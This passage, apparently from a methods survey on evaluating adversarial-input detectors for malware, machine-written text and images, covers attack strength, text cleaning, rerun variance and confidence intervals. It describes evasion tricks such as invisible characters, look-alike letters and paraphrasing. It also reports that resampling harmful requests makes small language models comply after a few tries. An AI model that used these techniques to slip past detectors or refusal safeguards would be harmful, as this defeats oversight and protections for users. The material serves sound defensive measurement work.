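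The detector's rate changes just as much, from 16% to 52%, if a broken app counts as a failed attack. The 52% is the share of the original 100 apps that are either caught or broken. If the tester instead excludes broken apps, the rate is the chance of catching an altered app that still works. That rate stays at 16% because the estimate assumes that working and broken apps evade Drebin equally often. This assumption may overstate the attack's success, because heavier changes probably help an app evade detection and also make it more likely to break. In that case, fewer than 48% of the apps both evade and work.

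These checks can also give wrong results. Scano and colleagues also tested their own attack, and 4 of its 50 apps failed. Two of those broke even when they were unpacked and rebuilt without changes, and the monitoring software lost part of the record for the other two. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and altered program five times and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases, but some of the differences may have been due to chance. Comparing two runs of the same unaltered program would show how often behaviour differs by chance.

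Checking only the file format takes less work, but a well-formed file may still not run. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that 92.4% of altered Windows files passed such checks, and lowers the attack success rate from 29.3% to 24.9% as a result. Multiplying 29.3% by the pass rate once gives about 27%, while the reported 24.9% is close to the result of multiplying by it twice.

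For text, researchers usually compare meaning by using another language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, then measuring how similar the lists are. Shill and Nandi found that average similarity to the original was 0.92 for versions with synonyms and 0.87 for paraphrases. *TH-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks that make machine text seem human, also scores fluency and complexity. But average similarity can be high even when some texts have changed meaning. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" changes one word and reverses the meaning, so people should read at least a sample.

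With images, a tight limit on pixel changes is usually enough to preserve the correct label, since a change of 3/255 per pixel rarely turns a cat into a dog. Some newer attacks change colours or objects without any such limit. *SCOOTER* (2025) sets out a procedure for having people judge whether they can see these changes. This is a stricter test than checking that the label still applies, because an image of a cat can be visibly edited and still show a cat.

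### Detection at increasing strength

Valid attacks vary in strength, which may be measured by the number of words changed, the limit on pixel changes, or the number of steps or queries the attacker is allowed. A security evaluation curve plots detection against one of these measures, with everything else fixed.

Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for eight spam filters, which combined two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. Each filter scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. The attacker knows the weights and may add or disguise up to a set number of words, starting with those that matter most. Biggio and colleagues measured partial AUROC, for FPRs up to 10%. Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well, and by 50 changed words their partial AUROCs had all fallen to zero. The filters differed only in between, where logistic regression with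 20,000 words did clearly best, so a test at either end of the curve would have missed these differences.

Curves can also cross. Here are two invented text detectors at the same FPR:

| Share of words replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of detector A | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| TPR of detector B | 75% | 72% | 65% | 55% |

A study that replaces 5% of the words would recommend A, and one that replaces 10% would recommend B.

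In Wan and Yang's results, two detectors swap rank by small margins when the attack runs for more steps. Against 40-step PGD, GeoLID caught 22.31% of successful attacks and Feature Squeezing, which looks for changes in CLIP's response when it simplifies the image, caught 21.46%. Against 100-step PGD with the same pixel limit, GeoLID caught 26.94% and Feature Squeezing caught 29.26%. The gap at 40 steps is only about 26 images, so the order there could be due to chance.

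Both detectors did better against the longer attack, as did four of the other six. CSR, which compares CLIP's features before and after filtering out some of the image's fine or coarse detail, rose from 77% to 94%. Extra steps probably push an image further into the wrong class and so leave a clearer trace. The most dangerous attack for a tampering detector may therefore be one that is only just strong enough to fool the classifier. Plotting the end-to-end ASR as well as the TPR would show how strong that attack is.

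A curve also shows whether the attack's success had levelled off by the highest strength tested. On a newer set of apps, AdvDroidZero's success rate against Drebin was 10%, 16%, 27% and 31% at 10, 20, 30 and 40 queries, before allowing for broken apps. The rate was still rising at 40 queries, so 31% is a poor guide to how well an attacker with 100 queries would do. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid choosing a strength in advance. They find the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image, then report the size that is enough for 90% of images. This gives only one point on the curve, so it can't show whether two curves cross elsewhere.

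### Cleaning the text first

Software can undo some alterations before the text reaches the detector. Shill and Nandi tested a cleaning program that deletes zero-width characters, reduces repeated spaces to one, and replaces 47 look-alike characters with the letters they imitate. It also applies a standard Unicode conversion that turns variant forms of a character into the plain one. They did not change the thresholds.

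After cleaning, the nine detectors regained 99–100% of their original TPR on text with zero-width characters and 90–100% on text with extra spaces. False alarms also fell. For example, the log-likelihood detector's FPR on human texts with zero-width characters dropped from 98.5% to 1.0%.

Look-alike letters were harder to undo. On RAID, a set of 47 character replacements restored the detectors to between 86% and 103% of their original TPR, raising Binoculars from 16% to about 72%. But those replacements were chosen to match RAID's attack, and they covered only 62% of the substituted characters in DetectRL. Unicode's own list of 1,861 replacements covered 98% of them, but it also altered 15% of the untouched RAID documents and raised the FPR of four of the nine detectors on unaltered human text.

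Cleaning did not undo synonym substitution, because the new words are ordinary and nothing marks them as replacements. The altered texts were as far from their originals after cleaning as before.

A low TPR under character edits may therefore mean only that nobody cleaned the text. A study has to report which cleaning steps it used, and someone choosing a detector should test it with the steps they will use in practice. A tampering detector also needs the raw text, since invisible characters are evidence of tampering. The detector in *Modeling the Attack* uses the difference between the raw and cleaned text as one of its signals.

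### Which generators wrote the text?

The choice of unaltered content can affect a detector's score more than the attack does. RAID's machine texts come from 11 language models, each used with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, and with sampling, which picks at random but favours probable words. Shill and Nandi calculated a separate AUROC on unaltered text for each of the 22 combinations. Binoculars scored a perfect 1.000 on ChatGPT with greedy decoding and 0.430, worse than guessing, on an older model called MPT with sampling. That gap of 0.570 is about three times the 0.181 that Binoculars lost under synonym substitution, the RAID attack that lowered its score most.

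The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because each combination has on average about 33 of the 720 machine texts, and noise pushes the best and worst of 22 results further apart than their true values. But this noise is far too small to explain a gap of 0.570, and the pattern held for eight of the nine detectors. The exception was the RoBERTa classifier, which lost 0.705 to zero-width characters.

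Length can change the TPR as well as the FPR. On Shill and Nandi's 50-word texts, Fast-DetectGPT's TPR fell from 72% to 32% with its FPR still at 1%, while Binoculars' TPR stayed about the same.

All the generators' texts are compared with the same human texts, so the AUROC on a mixture is the weighted average of the separate AUROCs. If 90% of the machine texts came from the ChatGPT setting and 10% from the MPT setting, Binoculars would score 0.943. With half from each, it would score 0.715. Changing the mixture alone would therefore lower the score by 0.228, which is more than any of RAID's attacks lowered it. On DetectRL, translating the machine texts into another language and back reduced Binoculars' score by more, about 0.36. Detection rates from two studies are comparable only if both report which generators they used, with what decoding, in what proportions and at what text lengths.

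## What changes from one rerun to the next?

Two runs of the same test can give different detection rates, even with the same detector design, attack and rule for setting the threshold, because parts of the experiment depend on chance. The standard deviation (SD) over repeated runs covers only the parts that the researchers randomized again for each run. Kaul and colleagues reported 97.40 ± 1.07% without stating which parts those were.

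### What a rerun can redraw

| Redrawn part | What the SD describes |
|---|---|
| Training seed | How much the rate depends on random starting weights and the order of the training examples |
| Training data | How much it depends on which examples the developer happened to collect |
| Calibration sample | How much the threshold, and so both the TPR and the FPR, depends on which innocent inputs set it |
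| Attack randomness | How much one run of the attack differs from another on the same inputs |
| Test sample | How much the rate depends on which inputs the tester picked |
| Sampled answers | How much the rate changes when a language model that acts as the detector answers again |

A single seed number often controls several of these at once.

A detector that needs no training and makes no random choices gives the same answers for the same inputs, so its SD over reruns is zero whether or not it is accurate. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) ran every experiment three times with newly drawn training texts and one fixed test set. Binoculars, which needs no training, had a TPR of 0.50 ± 0.00% at 1% FPR on the OUTFOX benchmark, below the 1% that random guessing would have caught.

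On the same benchmark, Binoculars had an accuracy of 86.62 ± 0.51% with 32 training texts. Its scores were the same in all three runs, but the accuracy threshold varied because it was set on training texts that differed between runs. Duan and colleagues set the TPR threshold on the test set, which stayed the same, so none of their SDs at 1% FPR include the uncertainty of calibrating a threshold on separate data.

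The SD can also be zero when something did change between reruns. Wan and Yang trained one of VoteAlign's three scoring models with five different seeds and tested it on the same 100,000 normal images each time, getting 8.0 ± 0.0 false alarms. On a new set of 100,000 normal images, the count would typically differ from its long-run average by about three (the square root of 8).

### How much can training change the result?

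Duan and colleagues were testing REACT, their own AI-text detector for people who have few labelled examples. REACT trains the detector alongside a language model that rewrites texts to sound more human, so that the detector learns from the rewrites too. These are its results on two benchmarks, with no attack on the test texts:

| Training texts | RAID, accuracy | RAID, TPR at 1% FPR | SemEval, TPR at 1% FPR |
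|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.30 ± 0.90 | 33.07 ± 27.01 | 63.35 ± 11.30 |
| 64 | 84.55 ± 3.78 | 64.32 ± 13.68 | 73.24 ± 7.19 |
| 128 | 87.42 ± 0.86 | 71.84 ± 2.29 | 72.62 ± 15.72 |
| 256 | 92.43 ± 1.52 | 83.33 ± 3.58 | 78.84 ± 18.30 |

Three runs with TPRs of 6%, 33% and 60% would produce a figure like 33 ± 27. Someone who trains REACT once on 32 texts could get a usable detector or one that misses nearly everything, and accuracy would be a poor guide to which, since its SD was only 0.90 points. TPR at 1% FPR varies more because it depends on a few of the highest-scoring human texts.

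More training data made the results on RAID much steadier, but on SemEval the SD was larger with 256 texts (3.58) than with 32 (2.29). This difference does not show that more data made the SemEval results less steady, because an SD from three runs is a rough estimate that one bad run can inflate.

The same study gives REACT's average TPR over the four RAID rows as 63.14 ± 11.64, where 11.64 is the average of the four SDs. If the four results varied independently, the SD of their average would be only about 7.6, because high and low results would partly cancel.

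New training texts are one source of this variation, but the seed alone can have a large effect. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifiers differed only in their seeds, and training stopped once each reached 99.4% accuracy. A verifier then checked every classifier on the same 100 test images, with five minutes per image to try to prove that changing each pixel by no more than a given limit could not alter the classifier's answer.

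At a limit of 0.007, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3 of the 100 images per classifier. The standard deviation across the ten classifiers was 28.9 images (given as 28.8 at one point in the text), and the best and worst classifiers differed by 83 images. The standard deviation of the ten classifiers' accuracy was 0.057 percentage points.

The 28.9 measures how much the classifiers varied in proven robustness, not in detection rate. The experiment involved no detector and no attack, and an image without a proof may still be safe, because the verifier can run out of time. The SD also depends on the limit. It was 22.3 at 0.006, where the average was 81.6, and 20.5 at 0.008, where the average was 22.3. An average near 0 or 100 leaves less room for the classifiers to differ. Even so, classifiers that were almost equally accurate on ordinary images differed widely in robustness, so a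 detector whose results on unaltered inputs hardly change from seed to seed could still vary a lot under attack.

A hundred images is a small sample, so some of these differences could come from the choice of images. To check, Le and Cao split the images into two halves of 50 and compared each classifier's counts on the two halves. At the 0.007 limit, the correlation was 0.986. They repeated the experiment with classifiers that recognise frost in photographs of Mars. At one limit, the SD was 5.9 and the correlation between halves was only 0.311.

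A standard formula from the theory of exams, known as Spearman–Brown, turns the correlation r between two halves into the share of the variance that would carry over to a new set of 100 images:

share that carries over = 2r / (1 + r)

This gives 99% for the digits and 47% for the Mars photographs, although ten classifiers are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A developer who picks the best of ten seeds should expect it to keep nearly all of its lead on new digits, but only about half on new Mars photographs. Reporting the best seed's score on the images used to choose it would overstate how good it is.

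### Adding up the sources of variation

If the random parts of an experiment act independently, their variances (the squares of their SDs) add up:

total variance = σ²(training) + σ²(calibration) + σ²(attack) + σ²(test sample) + σ²(sampled answers)

Here σ²(training) includes the variance from both the seed and the training data. When parts interact, for example because one attack seed happens to work well against one trained detector, the sum needs extra terms.

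A source of variation that the researchers hold fixed adds nothing to the SD they measure, but it can still make their result differ from someone else's. The largest source dominates the total SD. For example, SDs of 4 points and 0.5 points combine to 4.03 points, so removing the smaller one would barely change the total.

To measure two parts separately, a tester can use a nested design, which repeats one random step several times within each repetition of another. In this invented example, the tester trains a detector with three seeds and attacks each trained detector with three attack seeds of its own. The numbers are detection rates in per cent:

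| Training seed | Lowest attack result | Middle | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90 |
| B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 94 |
| C | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98 |

The overall mean is 94. Its standard error should be calculated from the three seed means, 90, 94 and 98, because results from the same seed aren't independent. If seed A happened to produce a weak detector, all three of its results are low. The three means have an SD of 4, and dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of about 2.3. The nine individual results have an SD of 3.49, and treating them as independent by dividing by the square root of nine would give a standard error of about 1.2, about half as large.

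With a training seeds and b attack seeds for each, the general formula is

variance of the overall mean = σ²(training) / a + σ²(attack) / (a × b)

The attack results around each mean have an SD of 0.5, so σ²(attack) is 0.25. The three means have a variance of 16. Attack seeds contribute 0.25/3 of this, which leaves about 15.9 for σ²(training). The variance of the overall mean is then 5.31 from training plus 0.03 from attack seeds. Running 100 attack seeds per detector instead of three would leave the standard error at 2.3. Training nine detectors and attacking each once would reduce it to about 1.3, with the same number of attack runs but six more training runs.

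The formula changes if every trained detector is tested on the same attacked inputs. This is common with tampering detectors, because an attack that targets only the classifier only has to run once. A lucky attack run then affects every detector's result, so the attack term becomes σ²(attack) / b, and training more detectors doesn't shrink it. With a single set of attacked images, researchers can't estimate that term. A test set shared by all the runs has the same effect.

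The right figure to report depends on the claim. The 2.3 suits a researcher who says that a training method yields detectors with an average detection rate of 94%. A company that has trained and installed detector A needs A's own rate, which is 90% with a standard error of about 0.3 over attack seeds. If the company retrains every month, the relevant figure is the SD of 4, which describes how far one month's detector is likely to be from the average.

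Wan and Yang's tests of VoteAlign included two kinds of rerun. In the first, they retrained the three scoring models with five seeds but kept the same support vector machine, which serves as a second test and can cancel alarms. The TPR was 99.96 ± 0.01%, with 27.2 ± 1.3 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. In the second, they refitted every trained part ten times, each time on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training pool. VoteAlign missed an average of 1.8 of the 3,066 attacks, a TPR of 99.94%, and raised about 29 false alarms.

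The refitted support vector machine, used alone, raised 47.8 ± 9.5 false alarms, so the smaller study had held fixed a part that can vary considerably. The extra variation was hard to see in VoteAlign as a whole. The SD of its partial AUROC was 0.0004 over the ten complete refits and 0.0005 over the five seeds, and with so few runs that difference is not meaningful. Both SDs are small partly because its score was already close to 100%, which left little room for variation.

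All of these runs used the same attacked images, normal images and calibration set. An SD of 0.01 percentage points in the TPR corresponds to less than half a missed attack. A fresh set of 3,066 attacks would typically change the count by about one miss, or 0.04 percentage points, so the choice of attacked images, which neither study redrew, may be the largest source of uncertainty in the TPR. In Wan and Yang's separate test of calibration sets, increasing the set from 3,000 to 10,000 normal images narrowed the range of TPRs by 92%.

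### Many draws from one pool

Redrawing the test inputs takes little compute, so a paper can easily report a very large number of repetitions. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) averages every result over 1,000. Its method compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones and tests whether the two groups differ more than chance would explain. The detection rate is therefore the share of attacked batches it flags, not individual images, with a 5% limit on false alarms for clean batches.

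For the tests on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images in advance, then ran ten trials, each with 100 random batches of usually 50 images. They attacked the same classifier throughout, and their method needs no training. The results therefore vary with the choice of images and the random steps inside the test, but not with training.

The paper describes the figures after its "±" signs as SDs, but their sizes fit standard errors better. Each batch gives a yes or a no, so when the method flags about half the batches, the SD of a single outcome is 0.5. The rate in a trial of 100 batches should then have an SD of about 0.05, and the mean of all 1,000 batches should have a standard error of about 0.016. Against one weak attack, the reported result is 0.528 ± 0.015, which is close to the expected standard error.

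A thousand repetitions also provide less evidence than they seem to. The ImageNet tests drew a thousand batches of 50 from a pool of only 500 attacked images, so they used each image about 100 times. More batches bring the estimate closer to the detection rate for that pool, attack run and classifier, but they won't correct the result if those 500 images happen to be unusually easy to detect.

### Detectors that sample their answers

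A detector can also be a language model prompted to judge each input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get a different verdict on a rerun. A number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. It isn't clear how much this randomness affects detection rates, but there is evidence from a related decision, whether a model refuses a harmful request.

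In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small language models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had answers with different labels.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next word, reduced the variation, but between 5% and 12% of requests still received different labels across the five seeds. Rounding differences in calculations on graphics chips probably explain much of this. One model, Qwen 2.5, gave identical text all five times for only 17.6% of requests.

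Some of the variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to the identical answers for 9 of them. For Llama 3.1, it did so for only 1 of 643. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which likely contributed. Labelling a fixed text is closer to a detector's task than answering a request, although this judge labelled refusals rather than machine writing. A test of a language-model detector should state the temperature and the number of answers per input, and check whether identical inputs get identical verdicts.

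The overall detection rate can stay nearly constant across reruns even when individual verdicts change. Suppose a detector always catches 910 of 1,000 altered texts, never catches 10, and catches each of the other 80 half the time. Its average detection rate is 95%, and the SD over reruns is only about 0.45 points, because the extra catches and extra misses mostly cancel out. This small SD understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the same text, since each of those 80 texts has a new chance of evading detection every time.

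### Averaging over tries, or counting the worst

Many attacks have random steps too. Projected gradient descent can start from a random point within the pixel limit, and a paraphrasing model can produce a different version each time. Repeating an attack from a new random start is called a restart. The mean and SD are suitable for summarizing results across training seeds but not across restarts, because the attacker can't control the detector's training seed but can restart the attack and keep the version that works.

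Let c(i, r) be 1 if the detector catches input i on restart r, and 0 if it doesn't. With N inputs and R restarts, there are two ways to summarise the results:

average rate = (1 / NR) × Σᵢ Σᵣ c(i, r)

worst-case rate = (1 / N) × Σᵢ minᵣ c(i, r)

The average rate is the chance of catching an attacker who runs the attack once and submits the result. The worst-case rate counts an input as caught only if the detector catches the result of every restart, so it applies to an attacker who can find one that goes undetected.

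Suppose the detector catches 90% of inputs on each of five restarts. If it misses the same inputs every time, the worst-case rate is also 90%. If it misses a different tenth of the inputs each time, the worst-case rate is 50%. If the misses are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The average rate is 90% in all three cases, and the SD across restarts is zero. A tester has to keep the result for each input on each restart to tell these cases apart.

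An attack on a tampering detector succeeds only if it fools the classifier and gets past the detector on the same restart. The report should also state the number of restarts, since adding more can lower the worst-case rate but never raise it.

The worst-case rate assumes that the attacker can tell which version will pass, for instance by running a copy of the detector. An attacker without one has to submit each version and see what happens. If every try has an independent 95% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

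1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a detector catches 95% of single tries and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets past it is 1 − 0.599, or about 40%. For 50 tries, the chance is 92%. To keep it below 5% over ten tries, the detector would need to catch about 99.5% of single tries. An operator can also limit the number of tries, for example by blocking an account after a few alarms.

Real tries are seldom independent. A deterministic detector gives the same file the same verdict all ten times, so the chance of getting through stays at 5%. If the misses never fell on the same input twice, the chance would be 50%. The 1,000 texts in the earlier example are between these limits. After ten tries, nearly all of the 80 uncertain texts would have got through, along with the 10 that the detector never catches. That is about 9% of the texts, compared with 40% if the tries were independent,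 even though the average detection rate is 95% in both calculations.

Larsen's refusals follow a similar pattern, with compliance concentrated in a minority of requests. Of the 3,504 pairs of a model and a request across the four models, 454 (13%) had at least one compliant answer in 20. The average compliance rate was at least 3% at every temperature, so if every pair had had the same chance of compliance, at least 46% would have produced a compliant answer. Among the 454 pairs, the median expected number of tries before the model complied was two.

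When tries are correlated, the detector therefore keeps catching most inputs, but some are almost certain to get through. The strength of the correlation also depends on what the attacker changes between tries. Ten fresh paraphrases of an essay will probably give more varied results than ten submissions of one paraphrase, and an attacker who learns from each rejection may succeed more often than with either method. A tester can measure the effect by making the ten tries on each input and counting the inputs that get through at least once.

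## How uncertain is a reported detection rate?

A detector that catches 97 of 100 altered files might catch 93 or 99 of the next 100. Reports usually show this uncertainty with a "±" after the rate. The sign can stand for at least three quantities, each of which depends on what the tester repeated.

### Three meanings of "±"

Suppose a tester trains a detector three times and gets detection rates of 96%, 97% and 98%. With z₁ to zₙ for the n results and z̄ for their mean, the three quantities are

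standard deviation (SD): s = √( Σ (zᵣ − z̄)² / (n − 1) )

standard error = s / √n

95% confidence interval = z̄ ± t × s / √n

The SD measures how much single runs vary, while the standard error measures the uncertainty in their mean. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. The multiplier t accounts for s being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three results, 3.18 for four, and close to 1.96 for large numbers of results.

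Here the SD is 1.0, the standard error is 0.58 and the 95% interval is 97 ± 2.5. A reader who sees only "97 ± 1.0" after three runs can't tell which of these cases applies:

| What the 1.0 is | SD | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 1.0 | 0.58 | 97 ± 2.5 |
| Standard error | 1.7 | 1.0 | 97 ± 4.3 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 0.4 | 0.23 | 97 ± 1.0 |

Readers can seldom tell from the size of a ± figure what kind of uncertainty it describes. Suppose a study tests 1,000 attacked images and reports a detection rate of 97.4 ± 1.0%. The 1.0 could be a standard deviation over reruns, but a 95% interval for the uncertainty from the choice of images would also be about ±1.0 percentage points.

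According to the author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state whether an error bar is an SD or a standard error, how they calculated it, and which source of variation it captures. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) do this in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, for a detector that removes hidden commands from text before an AI agent reads it. They trained the detector with four seeds. Attacks tuned to the defence succeeded in 8.0% of cases on average, with an SD of 1.04 points and a 95% t-interval of ± 1.65 points. These are attack success rates for the whole agent, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a detection rate.

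### New inputs or new training runs?

The 97 files caught out of 100 need a different calculation, because each result is only a catch or a miss. With p for the observed rate and n for the number of inputs, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives 1.7 points. The textbook interval, p ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, and the upper end is impossible. The formula fails because it calculates the noise from the observed rate, as if that were the true one. Wilson's interval instead contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, using the amount of noise each of those rates would produce. With z = 1.96,

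centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

For 97 of 100, the centre is 95.3% and the half-width is 3.7 points, so the interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%.

The Wilson interval estimates how well one trained detector would do on further inputs of the same kind. If the three training runs shared a test set, their t-interval of 94.5% to 99.5% estimates how well the training method does, on average, on those particular inputs. A company that has already installed its detector needs the Wilson interval. A researcher who claims that a training method will produce good detectors for new inputs needs both, because the measured rate depends on both the random seed and the choice of test inputs, and sampling more of one doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the other. The square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, 1.7 and 0.58 points, gives a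 rough combined standard error of 1.8 points. Nearly all of it comes from having only 100 test inputs, so a larger test set would reduce it more than a fourth training run would.

### When does the textbook interval work?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the textbook interval for tests of language models. He treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set. The central limit theorem (CLT) implies that the average score over many independent questions roughly follows a bell curve. He suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. One of his examples is a coding test with only 164 questions.

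Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the textbook interval for tests with thousands of questions but reject it below a few hundred. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval did well, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For 97 detections out of 100, the Bayesian interval runs from 91.6% to 98.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

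The textbook interval's shortfall is much larger than 2.5 points for good detectors. The simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, and good detectors are near the top of that range, where the textbook interval does much worse. If a detector's true rate is 97% and the tester uses 100 inputs, then by the binomial distribution the textbook interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for Wilson's.

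A large test doesn't necessarily solve this. Bowyer and colleagues give the condition under which the textbook interval goes outside the possible range. For a high detection rate, it is

share missed < 1 / (1 + n/z²)

Multiplying both sides by n shows that the textbook interval passes 100% whenever there are fewer than about 3.8 misses. Three misses are too few whether the test has 100 inputs or 100,000, so for detectors the number of misses is a better guide to whether the interval is reliable than the number of inputs. Wilson's interval takes no more data or effort, so there is little reason to use the textbook one.

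### Rates near 100%

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which a result as bad or worse would have that probability. For 97 detections in 100 inputs, the interval runs from 91.5% to 99.4%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice. When the true rate is 97%, intervals computed from 100 inputs contain it about 99% of the time. The extra width may suit a security claim, where overstating the detection rate does more harm than understating it.

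Wan and Yang's image detector missed one of 3,066 attacks, an observed detection rate of 99.97%. The textbook interval for that rate runs from 99.90% to 100.03%, and the exact interval runs from 99.82% to just under 100%. The exact interval extends 0.15 points below the observed rate but only 0.03 above it, so a single "±" figure can't describe it.

When a detector misses nothing, the textbook standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point at 100%. A usable lower limit comes from asking how low the true rate could be without making a perfect score very unlikely. If the true rate is θ, the chance of catching all n inputs is θⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

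θ = 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − 3/n

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A detector that catches 100 of 100 inputs has a true rate of at least 97%, with 95% confidence. For 20 of 20, the exact limit is only 86%. A claim of at least 99% needs 299 catches without a miss, the same number as the minimum calibration set for a 1% false-positive rate, because the calculation is the same. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has a slightly lower limit, 96.4% for 100 of 100, because it puts only 2.5% in each tail.)

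Results over reruns can also produce impossible ranges. An accuracy of 96.47 ± 4.01 appears to run from 92.46% to 100.48%. If 4.01 is an SD, the figure may be correct, since four runs at 98.3% and one at 89.3% would produce almost exactly these numbers. However, the "±" form doesn't show that most runs were better than the average and one was much worse. If 4.01 is half the width of a confidence interval, the method used to calculate it was unsuitable, because the interval includes accuracies above 100%.

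Liu and colleagues report attack success rates near zero. On one benchmark, a fixed attack succeeded in 3.5% of cases on average, with an SD of 3.05 and a t-interval of ± 4.85, which extends to an impossible −1.35%. Cutting the interval off at zero would hide the impossible values, but the interval would still assume a bell curve. With only four runs, printing all four results is more informative. On another benchmark, the same attack never succeeded with any seed, giving 0.0 ± 0.00. The result didn't vary across the four seeds, but the attack might still succeed on new cases. Applying the rule of three to the number of distinct attack cases would give an upper limit on its success rate.

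### Why repeated trials are not new inputs

If a tester attacks 100 images ten times each, it is tempting to count 1,000 trials and report a much narrower interval. But the ten trials on one image share whatever makes that image easy or hard, so they tell the tester less about other images than ten new images would. Miller shows how much repetition can help. When each of n inputs gets K independent answers, the variance of the average score is

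( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

Here x is an input's long-run rate, so Var(x) measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and E[σ²] is the average random variation between answers to the same input. Repeating each input reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance. If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same file, repetition does not reduce the variance at all. Miller recommends averaging the answers for each input, then calculating the standard error from those n averages.

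This doesn't cover training seeds, because a new seed can change the results on all the inputs together. Their effect needs its own figure.

*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, reports the uncertainty from the limited number of images separately from the variation between random seeds. Each attack was run with three seeds on the same 713 fake images, and the majority result was taken for each image. In the main test, the detector classified 316 of the 713 images as real, so its detection rate was 55.7%, with a Wilson interval of 52.0% to 59.3% based on 713 images. Counting all 2,139 runs as separate samples would have narrowed the interval from about ±3.6 points to ±2.1 with no new images. The SD between seeds was at most 1.2 points for this attack.

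They also give a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which suits a buyer who worries only that the true rate is lower than reported. For these counts, it is about 52.5%.

Under the majority vote, an image that got past the detector with one seed out of three counts as caught, although an attacker who could try all three would have succeeded. The reported rate is therefore neither the average rate over single tries nor the worst-case rate.

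### Many variants of one source

Different texts can also be less independent than they look. Shill and Nandi's RAID sample contains 27,029 texts from only 2,160 source documents. A detector that easily recognises one essay will probably catch most paraphrases of it too.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results from one source are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different sources, and 1 if they are always the same. With m variants per source, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

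design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a tester makes ten paraphrases of each of 100 essays, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 paraphrases give about as precise an estimate as 182 independent ones. At a detection rate of 90%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points instead of the 0.95 that the simple formula gives.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a language model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score from one set to another was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Uncertainty intervals that ignored the templates had about the same width in both cases, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

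Miller calculates a clustered standard error directly from the results. With s for the score of each input (1 if caught, 0 if missed) and s̄ for the overall rate, the formula is

clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (over sources) Σ (over i ≠ j) (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers pairs of inputs from the same source. A pair adds to the total if both scores are above the average or both are below it, and subtracts from it otherwise. On a reading test with 588 passages and 9,622 questions, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On another reading test, with far fewer questions per passage, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the simple one.

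This method needs a reasonable number of sources. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also contain the true score too rarely in small tests. A test with a single source gives no information about how sources differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. On the tests with few sources, these wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

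Each essay counts as a source if the claim is about new essays by the same language models. If the claim is about language models that the tester hasn't tried, each model counts as one source, and RAID has only 11 models.

### Resampling the whole procedure

The intervals so far were calculated as if the detector's threshold were fixed, although it is estimated from the calibration set. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but allows it for more complicated measures, and a detection rate with an estimated threshold is one of them.

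The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. For a detector, it works like this:

1. Draw innocent source documents at random from the calibration set, with replacement, and set the threshold again from their scores.
2. Draw source documents for the altered inputs in the same way, taking all the variants of each one, and calculate the detection rate at the new threshold.
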